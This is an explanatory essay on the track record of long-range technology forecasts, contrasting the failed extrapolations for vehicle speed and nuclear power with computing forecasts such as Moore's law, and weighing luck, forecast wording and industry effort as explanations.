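# Why bold extrapolations of computing and communications proved right

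## What does it mean for a bold technology forecast to prove right?

A technology forecast is a prediction of what machines will be able to do, what people will use them for, or how many people will buy them. Forecasters often extrapolate, which means they plot past performance against time and extend the line into the future. A *bold extrapolation* is a forecast that a fast trend will continue at or near its current rate for ten years or more. Such forecasts have a poor record in most fields. The main exception is computing and communications, where some steep projections from the 1960s and 1970s held for decades.

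### The usual error and the exception

Travel speed was a favourite subject of forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1953 members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of human vehicles from prehistory onwards. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine (1961) described their curve in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. A walker manages 4 mph and a rider about 30; a train reached 128 mph in 1905. Each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but a new kind always took over, so the combined curve kept steepening. By Stine's account, the group used it to predict orbital velocity for late 1957, which is when Sputnik flew. Stine extended the same curve to near-infinite speeds by 1982, though he admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach them.

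Stine had some reason for his confidence, because cautious forecasts of spaceflight proved wrong. The editor of his essay recalled that just after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted the first crewed rocket in 1968 and a crewed trip to the Moon in about 2000. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. As late as 1967, F. H. Clauser complained, in a passage reprinted as *Conservatives*, that engineers avoid forecasting ever-accelerating progress and imagine a natural barrier that will flatten the curve. But speed did eventually reach a barrier. On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly reproduced a chart by George Whitesides, then head of the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic, showing top vehicle speed rising steadily for two centuries and then staying level for several decades. Airliners today cruise no faster than those of the 1960s.

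Forecasts for nuclear power also proved too optimistic. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research centre, suspected that fast-breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn, would be "widely built in the 1980s and 1990s" (quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). They were not, and in several countries ordinary reactors became more expensive instead of cheaper.

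In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but he lists wireless telephony and computers among the technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters. In these fields, the bolder forecasters were often more accurate than the careful ones.

### Steady growth and doubling times

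A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. The yearly percentage is the *improvement rate*, and the time the quantity takes to double is its *doubling time*. Something that improves by 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years; something that improves by 41 per cent a year doubles in two. If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

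N = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

On ordinary graph paper, steady doubling looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Taking logarithms of both sides of N = N₀ × 2^(t/T) gives log N = log N₀ + (t/T) × log 2, which is a straight line in t. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances upwards stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal additions. Growth at a constant percentage rate then shows as a straight line, a faster rate as a steeper line, and a slowdown as a bend.

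The straight line makes extrapolation look easier than it is, because a slight difference in slope turns into a vast difference in the forecast:

| Doubling time | Yearly improvement | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 20 years | Growth in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times | about 1 million times | about 1 billion times |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100 times | about 10,000 times | about 1 million times |
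| 2 years | 41% | 32 times | 1,024 times | about 33,000 times |
| 10 years | 7% | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |

Suppose two forecasters agree on everything except whether a doubling takes one year or two. Their forecasts are close at first, but after ten years one predicts a thousandfold gain and the other a 32-fold gain. After thirty years, the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 32,000.

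Extrapolating a respectable trend can quickly produce absurd results. By Stine's own figures, aeroplanes went from 30 mph in 1903 to Mach 2, roughly 1,300 mph, in 1952, doubling in speed about every nine years. At that pace, pilots would have been flying at some 60,000 mph fifty years later, more than twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

His forecast for 1982 rested on faster-than-exponential growth. He noticed that the combined speed curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, which means that the doubling time itself was shrinking. If successive doublings take ten years, then five, then two and a half, infinitely many of them fit into twenty years, and the curve becomes vertical on a particular date. A steady exponential has no such date, but it cannot continue for ever either. In Stanford University Libraries' *Interview with Gordon E. Moore* (1996), Moore, the chemist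 after whom Moore's law is named, remarked that any exponential "predicts a disaster if you extrapolate it far enough". A sensible test of an extrapolation therefore covers a stated span of years.

### Capability, application and market

People can forecast a machine correctly and still misjudge its buyers, and much confusion about famous predictions comes from mixing up the two. A *capability forecast* concerns a technical measure. Moore made one when he was director of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. At the time, a manufacturer got the lowest cost per component by putting about 50 components on a chip, and Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, expected the figure to double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. (With the doubling time later stretched to about two years, this became Moore's law.)

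An *application forecast* is a prediction that a technology will be put to a particular use. In his article, Moore predicted home computers ("or at least terminals connected to a central computer"), automatic controls for cars, and personal portable communications equipment. He gave no dates or quantities for any of them.

A *market forecast* is a prediction of how many people will buy something. Around 1970 the engineer Ted Hoff proposed that Intel, which Moore had co-founded, should make a microprocessor, a general-purpose computer on one chip. Rob Walker, who interviewed Moore for the Stanford oral history, repeated Hoff's recollection that the marketing staff said the world had about 10,000 minicomputers, a latecomer might win a fifth of that market, and 2,000 sales would not justify the effort. Moore remembered less resistance, and Intel went ahead. The estimate in Hoff's story treats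 the number of computers already in use as the limit on sales of a part that would go into many other things. One early customer, Moore told an audience in 2005, was automating a chicken house in California (Microprocessor Report, 2005). The often-quoted 1980 forecast for American mobile phones, which was too low by a factor of roughly a hundred, was also a market forecast.

Moore himself shows how much the three can differ in one person. He had predicted the home computer in print in 1965. Some years later, "long before Apple," an Intel engineer suggested building one, and Moore asked what anyone would want it for, according to his recollection reprinted in San Jose Inside's *Gordon E. Moore, Silicon Valley Pioneer and Intel Co-Founder, Dies at 94*. He told Engineer Live that he had forgotten his own forecast and that the only use he and his colleagues could think of was storing recipes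 in the kitchen. Personal computers later made Intel's fortune, but Moore's colleague Andy Grove, who became Intel's chief executive, told a reporter for a story carried by the public radio station KAZU (2012) that even after seeing Apple's early machines he could imagine only trivial uses for them.

Moore was right about the technology of the electronic wristwatch but wrong about its market. In 1965 he wrote that the electronic watch lacked only a display, and Intel later sold one of the first with a liquid crystal display. He expected it to grow into something like a pocket computer. Intel was charging $150 when Texas Instruments brought out a watch at $19.95 and, a year later, at $9.95. Moore recalled that by the time Intel left the business, the silicon in a watch cost less than the push pins on its case. The cheap electronics he had forecast had destroyed the market he had counted on.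 For years he wore what he called his fifteen-million-dollar watch as a warning to himself about consumer products.

### What counts as right

A bold extrapolation proves right when the predicted change is about as large as forecast and happens at about the forecast date. The forecast must also have been specific enough that it could have been wrong.

When growth is steady, an error in a forecast's size can also be expressed as an error in its date. Moore forecast ten doublings in ten years and by his own later count got nine, so the typical chip of 1975 had about half the components he expected. Because one doubling took about a year, his forecast was off by only about a year, and the actual doubling time was a little over thirteen months instead of twelve. In a technology that doubles every ten years, the same factor-of-two error would put a forecast off by a decade. It is therefore fairer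 to compare the number of doublings achieved with the number forecast than to measure the raw gap.

Most old forecasts are not specific enough to judge clearly. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in past forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead, and found few lessons that he could trust. Some of the forecasts were specific. One from 1967 expected installed power in the European Economic Community (presumably nuclear power, since the starting figure is so small) to grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. That implies a doubling every four and a half years, and anyone with the statistics can check it. Others were vague. A 1964 forecast expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. This resembles the internet, but Muehlhauser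 points out that the decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

By this standard, Moore's forecast of 65,000 components counts as a success, while his forecast of home computers, which had no date, is better described as a good guess. Stine gave a date for his computing forecast but hedged it. He wrote that by 1970 engineers "may" have built a computer with four billion circuits, the number he believed the brain had. They had not, but he had only said that it was possible.

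Muehlhauser adds that the credit a forecaster deserves also depends on how confident the forecast was and how difficult it was to make. Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred innovations as very likely by 2000 and said that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) describes a panel that judged fewer than half of them good and timely. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign of gross overconfidence, though he concedes that Kahn and Wiener were ambiguous about how far they meant to predict at all. Difficulty can be gauged by comparing a forecast with the result of a naive method. For a trend, the simplest such method is to assume that progress stops, which Stine thought was how laymen forecast. For chips, that assumption in 1965 would have given a figure for 1975 that was too low by a factor of about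 500, while Moore's forecast was too high by a factor of two. For the speed of airliners from the 1960s on, it would have been more accurate than the experts' forecasts.

Selection is still a problem. Muehlhauser observes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list the failures. People remember Moore's article because its prediction came true. If enough people extrapolate trends, a few will be right by luck, and later generations will reprint those forecasts.

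### Five candidate explanations

Luck may therefore explain computing's record. Other possible explanations are traits of the technology and its market, here called *structural features*. A structural feature can help explain the record only if computing and communications had it and aircraft or nuclear power lacked it. Ideally, an observer could also have seen it before the outcome.

- *Physical headroom* is the distance between what a technology achieves now and what physical law allows, and a trend has more room to run where that distance is large.
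- *Scale-down benefit* is an improvement in speed, cost or energy use that comes from making a device smaller, as when Moore noted in 1965 that a shrunken circuit can run faster on the same power per unit of area.
- *Modular design with fast iteration* means that engineers can change one component without redesigning the others, and so can try out many versions in a short time.
- *Elastic demand* means that when the price falls, people buy so much more that total spending rises, which gives producers the revenue to improve the product again.
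- *Sustained investment* means that firms and governments keep paying for the next version even as it grows dearer to develop, as Intel did in going from $3 million for its first products and plant in 1968 to factories of about $2.5 billion in the mid-1990s.

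## How much better did forecasts of computing and communications do than the rest?

The most direct evidence comes from the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely by 2000. Albright recruited eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities, who graded the forecasts independently on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 one that might still come true, a 4 one that was wrong, and a 5 one that left the judge wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

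About 45 per cent of the forecasts were accurate. Albright sorted them into nine fields: infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with about half at most in any other field.

Muehlhauser lists the four forecasts that the judges rated highest and the four that they rated lowest:

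| Rated highest | Rated lowest |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, from local to worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive use of computers in business | Human hibernation for hours or days |
| Satellite broadcasts straight to home receivers | Nuclear explosives for digging, mining and generating power |
| Many uses for lasers, from measuring to welding | Cheap and fairly effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles |

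Three of the four highest concern computers or communication, and Kahn and Wiener expected lasers to carry communications too. The rest of their list has a similar contrast. They foresaw real-time banking and credit systems, fax machines, and pagers that might double as pocket telephones, but also undersea colonies, personal flying platforms, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light cities.

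The average of 45 per cent includes the computing forecasts, so comparing computing with it understates the gap between computing and the other fields. The size of the gap depends on how many of the hundred forecasts were about computing. If the nine fields had equal shares, computing would have had about eleven forecasts, nine of them accurate, leaving 36 accurate forecasts among the other 89, or 40 per cent. If computing had twenty forecasts, sixteen of them accurate, the figure for the rest would be 36 per cent. In both cases, the computing forecasts came true about twice as often as the others.

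If the group was small, luck could have produced much of this. If someone draws eleven forecasts at random from a hundred of which 45 are accurate, the chance of getting nine or more accurate ones is about 1 in 100. But Albright compared nine fields, and the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is closer to 1 in 10. For a group of twenty with sixteen accurate, that chance is less than 1 in 200.

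These odds also assume that each forecast succeeded or failed independently, which is doubtful. Bank networks, pagers and business computing all needed cheap electronics, so forecasts of them were likely to come true together. The many successes in computing may therefore reflect one good guess about electronics.

### Were the computing forecasts easier?

Nobody in 1967 polled experts on the same hundred innovations, so Muehlhauser finds it hard to say how surprising any of them would have seemed. If most engineers already expected businesses to rely on computers, Kahn and Wiener deserve little credit for predicting it.

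A crude baseline that takes no knowledge is to reject every forecast on the list. This would have been right about 55% of the time, ten percentage points more often than Kahn and Wiener, but only about one time in five on the computing forecasts. Kahn and Wiener's optimism therefore did better than the baseline in computing and worse across the other eight fields taken together.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence is also easier to defend in computing. After the hundred very likely innovations, they listed 25 less likely ones, described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser converts this into a probability of 17 to 83 per cent. If everything on the main list was likelier than that, they gave each innovation there a chance of more than 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser accepts their figure of 90 to 95 per cent. The computing forecasts were about 80 per cent accurate, somewhat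 short of that figure. But Muehlhauser cites a review of research in which ordinary people who claimed to be 90 per cent sure of an answer were right only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. In computing, then, Kahn and Wiener were about as overconfident as anyone else, though they were far more overconfident in the other fields.

The wording of the forecasts complicates the comparison. Muehlhauser reports that the judges differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had occurred. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least about ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Albright's pass mark penalized ambiguous forecasts. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and one gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. If the computing forecasts were more plainly worded than the rest, some of their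 advantage came from the scoring method.

Some of the computing forecasts, however, were very easy to satisfy. "Pervasive business use of computers" included no number, and large companies were already using computers in 1967. The forecast of cheap communication listed satellites, lasers and light pipes as technologies the system would "perhaps" use, so it could come true whichever of them engineers chose. By contrast, hibernation for months requires a specific biological feat, and the forecast about nuclear explosives required people to adopt one particular method for jobs they could already do in other ways. A forecast has more ways to come true if it describes a service that people want and leaves the method open.

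But Kahn and Wiener also wrote loose forecasts in other fields, such as new sources of power for ground transport and "relatively effective" control of appetite and weight. The judges still passed no more than about half of the forecasts in any field outside computing. Loose wording probably raised the computing score, but it cannot easily explain a two-to-one gap.

Albright argues that accurate long-term forecasts were possible because the technologies behind computing and communication had already been growing more capable and cheaper for some time by 1967, when Moore's law was two years old. Falling costs also made innovation cheaper, so more people could contribute and keep the trend going. He recommends looking for other technologies with the same pattern. This explanation fits the scores, but Albright arrived at it after he knew which field's forecasts had done best. A forecaster in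 1967 would have had to distinguish the lasting trends from several that were about to end.

### Other graded forecasts

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, also found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those fifty years had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped little, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject did not help. If the same was true in 1967, Kahn and Wiener's success with computers probably did not come from knowing more about computers than about medicine or aircraft.

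Wise also found that people who predicted no change were neither more nor less accurate than people who predicted change. The sceptic who outscored Kahn and Wiener by rejecting their whole list would therefore have had no such advantage over the forecasters of 1890 to 1940. Wise found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself.

Apart from Kahn and Wiener's, the best-known computing forecasts from the 1960s come from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an early use of the Delphi technique, which polls experts in several rounds. The experts answer questionnaires separately. Between rounds they see a summary of everyone's answers, with some of the reasons behind them, and can revise their own answers. The aim is to share arguments without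 letting the most persuasive speaker win or people cling to an opinion because they have already stated it in public.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, each went through four questionnaires about two months apart. For each proposed development, the experimenters worked out the year by which each respondent gave it an even chance of having happened, and took the median.

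The answers sometimes changed a lot between rounds. The median date for wide and socially accepted use of drugs to change personality was 2050 at first and 1983 two questionnaires later. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question in the meantime, and they suspected that sharper wording was one reason opinions converged. Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that the agreed date is right.

The automation panel considered 25 developments. Several of the technical ones now exist in recognisable form, including direct links from shops to banks for checking credit and recording sales, automated searches of legal information, and automatic translation. The panel did worse on social consequences, which matches Wise's finding about effects. No universal language has evolved from automated communication, countries do not legislate by automated plebiscite, and no international agreement uses the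 output of automation to guarantee a minimum income to the world's population. Some items are nearly impossible to grade. For example, the panel expected the automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the workforce, and a grader would have to decide whether a clerk who moved to a different office job had been displaced.

In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, written for RAND, Bauman (2020) found that many of the predictions in Gordon and Helmer's study had come true, among them artificial organs, oral contraceptives, automated translators and robots that replaced some workers. She also reported clear misses, such as the forecast that world population would reach 8 billion by 2100, when it had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020. Gordon and Helmer had pointed out that their panel expected much slower growth than extending the past trend would give, and in this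 case the panel was too cautious.

Bauman did not check the dates of the forecasts that came true. Mullins (2018), of the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, did check them in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which graded forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. If the forecasters had given a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. Of the forecasts Mullins could check, 12 of 32 from Kahn and Wiener's book were right, but only 11 of 61 from the RAND study. She estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time, so the RAND experts did no better than chance.

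Mullins reports that demographic forecasts succeeded 41 per cent of the time, technology forecasts 37 per cent, energy forecasts 31 per cent and economic forecasts 18 per cent. Technology as a whole was therefore not unusually predictable. But her technology group combines computing with other technologies, so it cannot confirm or refute Albright's result. The case for a special advantage in computing rests mainly on his study of one list.

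One of her results suggests that computing was not the only predictable field. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which based its forecasts on quantitative trends, got 19 of 28 right (68 per cent) under a stricter timing rule than Albright's. A second NASA document, on space technology from 1980 to 2000, got only 15 of 37 right, so space was no more uniformly predictable than other subjects.

Across all the documents, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and forecasts from expert opinion 16 per cent. The two groups differed in subject as well as method, so the gap offers only limited support for Albright's advice to follow trends. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, and most of the trend forecasts came from one NASA document and one United Nations document on urban population.

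Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to date an event too late as too early, but this result covers only events that eventually happened. It leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts, such as human hibernation by 2000, because there is no actual date to compare with the predicted one.

### Kurzweil's two scores

If the growth of computing made the future easier to predict, the forecasters who relied on it most should have good records. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has based his forecasts on exponential growth since the 1980s, and he claims that 86 per cent of them have come true. An independent check of a Wikipedia list of his predictions put the figure at 7 per cent.

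The higher figure covers 147 predictions, of which 115 were graded correct and another 12 "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Without those 12, the score would still be 78 per cent, so leniency about near misses explains little of the gap. Unless the two lists differ a great deal, most of the gap must come from decisions about whether a predicted thing had happened at all. Someone who grades his own forecasts can choose the reading under which he was right, while a strict outsider may insist on the literal wording. Assessments of the RAND forecasts differed in a similar way, but by less, because Bauman looked for rough resemblance and Mullins for an event near a date.

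Neither of Kurzweil's scores is directly comparable with Albright's 80 per cent. Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had appeared at any time in 33 years, whereas Kurzweil often predicted a particular date, which is harder to get right.

He did best when he applied a measured trend to a narrow task. He calculated from the speed of special-purpose computers that a machine would beat the world chess champion in 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. That was an excellent forecast by the standard of date and size set out earlier.

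In 2001 Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to human life expectancy. He wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year, so that a person's expected remaining years would stop shrinking. In fact it was rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Most of the worldwide gain came from a fall in early deaths, which gives little reason to expect faster gains among people who already live long lives. The ten years passed without the change, and by 2016 he was giving 2029 as the date.

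Kurzweil also made a mistake about computing, not just medicine. He believed that the growth rate of computing power was itself growing exponentially, and supported this with a curve fitted to the shrinking size of transistors, the switches on a chip. But he included one point from before silicon chips existed, which lay on a different trend and made the curve bend upwards. Stine's combined curve of vehicle speeds had bent upwards for much the same reason. Chip engineers at the time widely expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

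## What did Gordon Moore forecast, and how long did it hold?

Most of the computing forecasts that came true, from business computers to Kurzweil's chess machine, depended on electronics becoming steadily cheaper. Moore's 1965 article is the best-known forecast of that trend. Moore first wrote it as an internal Fairchild document to encourage customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers (Laws, 2015, *Moore's Law@50*). He recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* that many people then thought only the military could afford integrated circuits. He therefore had a commercial reason for optimism, and his argument was mainly about cost.

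### The 1965 article

An integrated circuit puts many transistors, and in those days resistors too, on one piece of silicon. In a simple circuit, extra components add almost nothing to the cost of the silicon and its package, so the cost per component falls as their number rises. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and one defect can ruin the chip. Suppose that a chip costs C to make and has n components, and that a share Y(n) of such chips work. The cost per working component is then

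C / (n × Y(n)).

Doubling the number of components on a chip lowers the cost per component only if the share of working chips falls by less than half. In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, and the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level.

Moore plotted the cheapest number for each year on a logarithmic scale and drew a line through five points. He did not name the chips. David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, identified them decades later from a note in Moore's handwriting that a colleague, Harry Sello, had kept for fifty years. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore’s Law Artifacts*, matched the note to a photograph of chips that Sello had assembled for one of Moore's talks in 1967. The counts below come from Laws and from EE Journal's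 *Moore’s Law and the Seven Devices*:

| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Yearly doubling from 1 in 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half shift register (probably) | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 | Shift register | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 | Gate array | 264 (estimate) | 256 |

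Moore's article used only the first five, and Fairchild had not yet released the fifth when he drew his line. The chips of 1966 and 1967 fell almost exactly on that line, but this is a weak test because Sello chose them to illustrate the trend.

Moore's trend line starts at one component in 1959, so doubling every year takes it to 65,536 in 1975. He had data for the first six doublings, extended the trend by another ten, and checked whether anything would prevent it. Manufacturers were already precise enough to fit a quarter of a million components on a square inch, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of that area. Moore knew of no physical limit on the share of chips that work. He thought heat would be manageable because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. His forecast for 1975 therefore did not depend on smaller transistors.

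Moore expected the biggest gains in large systems such as computers and telephone exchanges. He also mentioned home computers, automatic car controls and portable communications, but these were still remote. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) points out that Xerox's pioneering Alto personal computer was nearly a decade away, and that the car phones of 1965 needed radio transmitters the size of a bucket seat.

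### The 1975 revision

Moore, by then at Intel, returned to the subject at an engineering conference in 1975. His newest data point was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits in charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which hold information as packets of electric charge and pass them along a row of electrodes. He later counted nine doublings, which would give the chip about 32,000 components, or two per bit. Processors were much simpler; a microprocessor from 1974, for example, had about 4,500 transistors.

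Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, also explained the growth in components per chip since 1959. The largest chips had become about 20 times bigger, and finer lines had allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, but sixteen yearly doublings amount to about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had made room for more components by using less of the chip for wiring and for insulation between components.

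CCD memories already came close to the densest possible packing, so Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He saw no reason for the other two sources of growth to slow down. Those two had supplied a little over nine of the sixteen doublings, or about one every 21 months. Moore concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

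Moore was right about the new, slower rate but wrong about when it would begin. Mollick (2006) explains that natural background radiation disrupted CCD memories, which failed as products. Growth therefore slowed almost at once instead of around 1980, and chips had fewer components than Moore had forecast. Mollick adds that Moore's position let him see developments in the industry a year or two before most people. That may have helped him see the slowdown coming, but it cannot explain why the new rate lasted for decades.

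### The two-year rule against the record

To turn a two-year doubling into a forecast, one has to choose a starting chip. Starting from the 65,536 components on Moore's line for 1975, the rule gives about 2.2 trillion in 2025. Starting from the 1974 microprocessor, it gives about 0.2 trillion. The table compares both versions with transistor counts from Laws and the Los Angeles Times:

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Forecast from 4,500 in 1974 | Forecast from 65,536 in 1975 |
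|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Intel Pentium | nearly 5 million | 6.5 million | 67 million |
| 2004 | Intel Itanium 2 | 592 million | 147 million | 1.5 billion |
| 2010 | Largest Intel and AMD processors | over 1 billion | 1.2 billion | 12 billion |
| 2015 | Nvidia graphics chip | over 9 billion | 6.7 billion | 69 billion |

Starting from the 1974 microprocessor fits a two-year doubling far better. Going from 4,500 transistors to 9 billion takes about 21 doublings in 41 years, or one every 23 or 24 months, while starting from 65,536 gives one every 28 months. The end point matters too. In 2005 the Los Angeles Times gave an average of 21 months since 1975, which matches the rate from the 1974 microprocessor to the Itanium 2, a server chip with an unusually large memory on board.

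For processors, a two-year doubling held for about forty years. The microprocessor is the fairer starting point for the trend line because starting there compares processors with processors, whereas 65,536 was a forecast for 1975, and that year's memory chip reached only half of it. The gap between the two lines never closes, so a chip with 200 billion transistors in 2025 would be roughly on schedule by the line from the microprocessor and about seven years late by the line from 65,536.

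### How the meaning changed

In 1965 Moore described the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips available. In the early 1980s people applied Moore's law to the density of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main type of computer memory, later to the number of transistors in processors, and then to speed. But chips became faster mainly through Dennard scaling, the 1974 rule that shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in proportion makes it run faster at the same power per unit of chip area. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

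The doubling time changed as well. By the 1990s magazines were writing that performance doubled every 18 months. Mollick asked other writers where that figure came from and none could trace it, and according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019), Moore insisted he had never said it. Mollick's fit to 43 DRAM chips, from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, gave a doubling time of about 26 months. Over twenty years, doubling every 18 months gives a 10,000-fold increase and doubling every 26 months gives a 600-fold one, so the two versions of Moore's law differ by a factor of about seventeen.

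Mollick also argues that a famous graph made early progress look smoother than it was. Moore's 1975 chart had no chips from 1965 to 1968, and he later explained that few products of those years came close to the potential limit. In 1977 his Intel colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the chart in *Science* without the restriction to complex circuits, so it seemed to cover chips in general. Mollick believes the missing chips would have fallen below the line, though he could not find exact counts. The Fairchild chips Laws identified are evidence against this for 1966 and 1967, but they come from one company and one man's selection.

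Moore made a ten-year forecast in 1965 and a new one in 1975, and both came close. They were not a single prediction that has held since 1965. If the yearly doubling he forecast in 1965 had continued until 1995, a chip would have had 69 billion components, about 14,000 times as many as a Pentium had.

### Did the industry make the forecast come true?

Many writers call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Laws records that Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, called it "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into" in 2002. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software from many companies, none of which wants to finish years before the others. An agreed date solves this problem, and American chipmakers began publishing joint roadmaps of what each generation would require. The engineering association IEEE now publishes an international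 version.

Mollick gives more weight to competition. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government paid about $250 million, 40 per cent of the cost, for a joint research programme with the country's five main electronics companies. In the next DRAM generation, which stored 64 kilobits, American firms tried to add innovations that would also serve the generation after it, and they ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. The first seller of a DRAM could build up volume and cut prices before rivals arrived, so firms lost money if they moved too slowly or if they attempted too much and were delayed. Mollick argues that before the Japanese entered, the American delays would simply have postponed the whole generation.

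Shared targets and competition can explain why progress was so regular, but they explain its speed less convincingly. Chips improved fastest before 1975, the year Moore revised his forecast. He told Mollick that he did not think anybody was planning a business even around the revised forecast, so the first one is unlikely to have driven the earlier growth. The industry also adjusted the target to what it could achieve, since the 26-month pace became known as Moore's law only after firms were already keeping to it.

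### More researchers for each doubling

Keeping to the schedule became much more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They calculated how many researchers 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers could have hired with their research spending, at the wages of highly educated workers. Between 1971 and 2014, that number rose 8-fold on their narrowest count of relevant spending and 26-fold on their broadest.

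An 18-fold rise in the number of researchers over some 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more researchers than the last. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, as the calculation assumes, then in 2014 a workforce of the 1971 size would have needed about 36 years for one doubling. This is strong evidence that effort kept the trend going, rather than a law of nature. Firms also got past obstacles that they had expected to stop them. According to Mollick, chipmakers thought in the late 1970s that the usual way of printing circuits with light would stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some developed costly alternatives. Improvements kept the existing method in use for decades.

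But other industries increased their research just as steeply and got much less for it. Bloom and colleagues found that research on corn and soybean seeds grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. Yields of the four crops they studied grew by about 1.5 per cent a year, a rate that doubles yields in about 46 years. Pharmaceutical research grew ninefold from 1970 to 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend.

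The comparison is imperfect because the two budgets started at different sizes, and a 23-fold rise in a small seed budget may still fund less research than an 18-fold rise in a large chip budget. Even so, both crops and chips improved at a roughly constant rate as research effort rose. Rising effort can therefore explain how long the chip trend lasted, but not why a doubling took two years for chips and nearly half a century for corn.

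### Density in 2026

Chipmakers still bring out new generations, but each adds far fewer transistors per unit of area than earlier ones did. The generations' names no longer describe any physical dimension, as Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* explains. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its current "2-nanometre" process N2. Its successor, A14, is due in 2028 and will fit just over 20 per cent more logic circuits into the same area, according to TechNode's *TSMC to begin production of next-gen A14 1.4nm process in 2028* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* gives the gain as 23 per cent. Since new generations now arrive about every three years, that is roughly 7 per cent a year, or a doubling every ten years. By Stine's figures, the speed of aeroplanes grew at a slightly higher rate between 1903 and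 1952.

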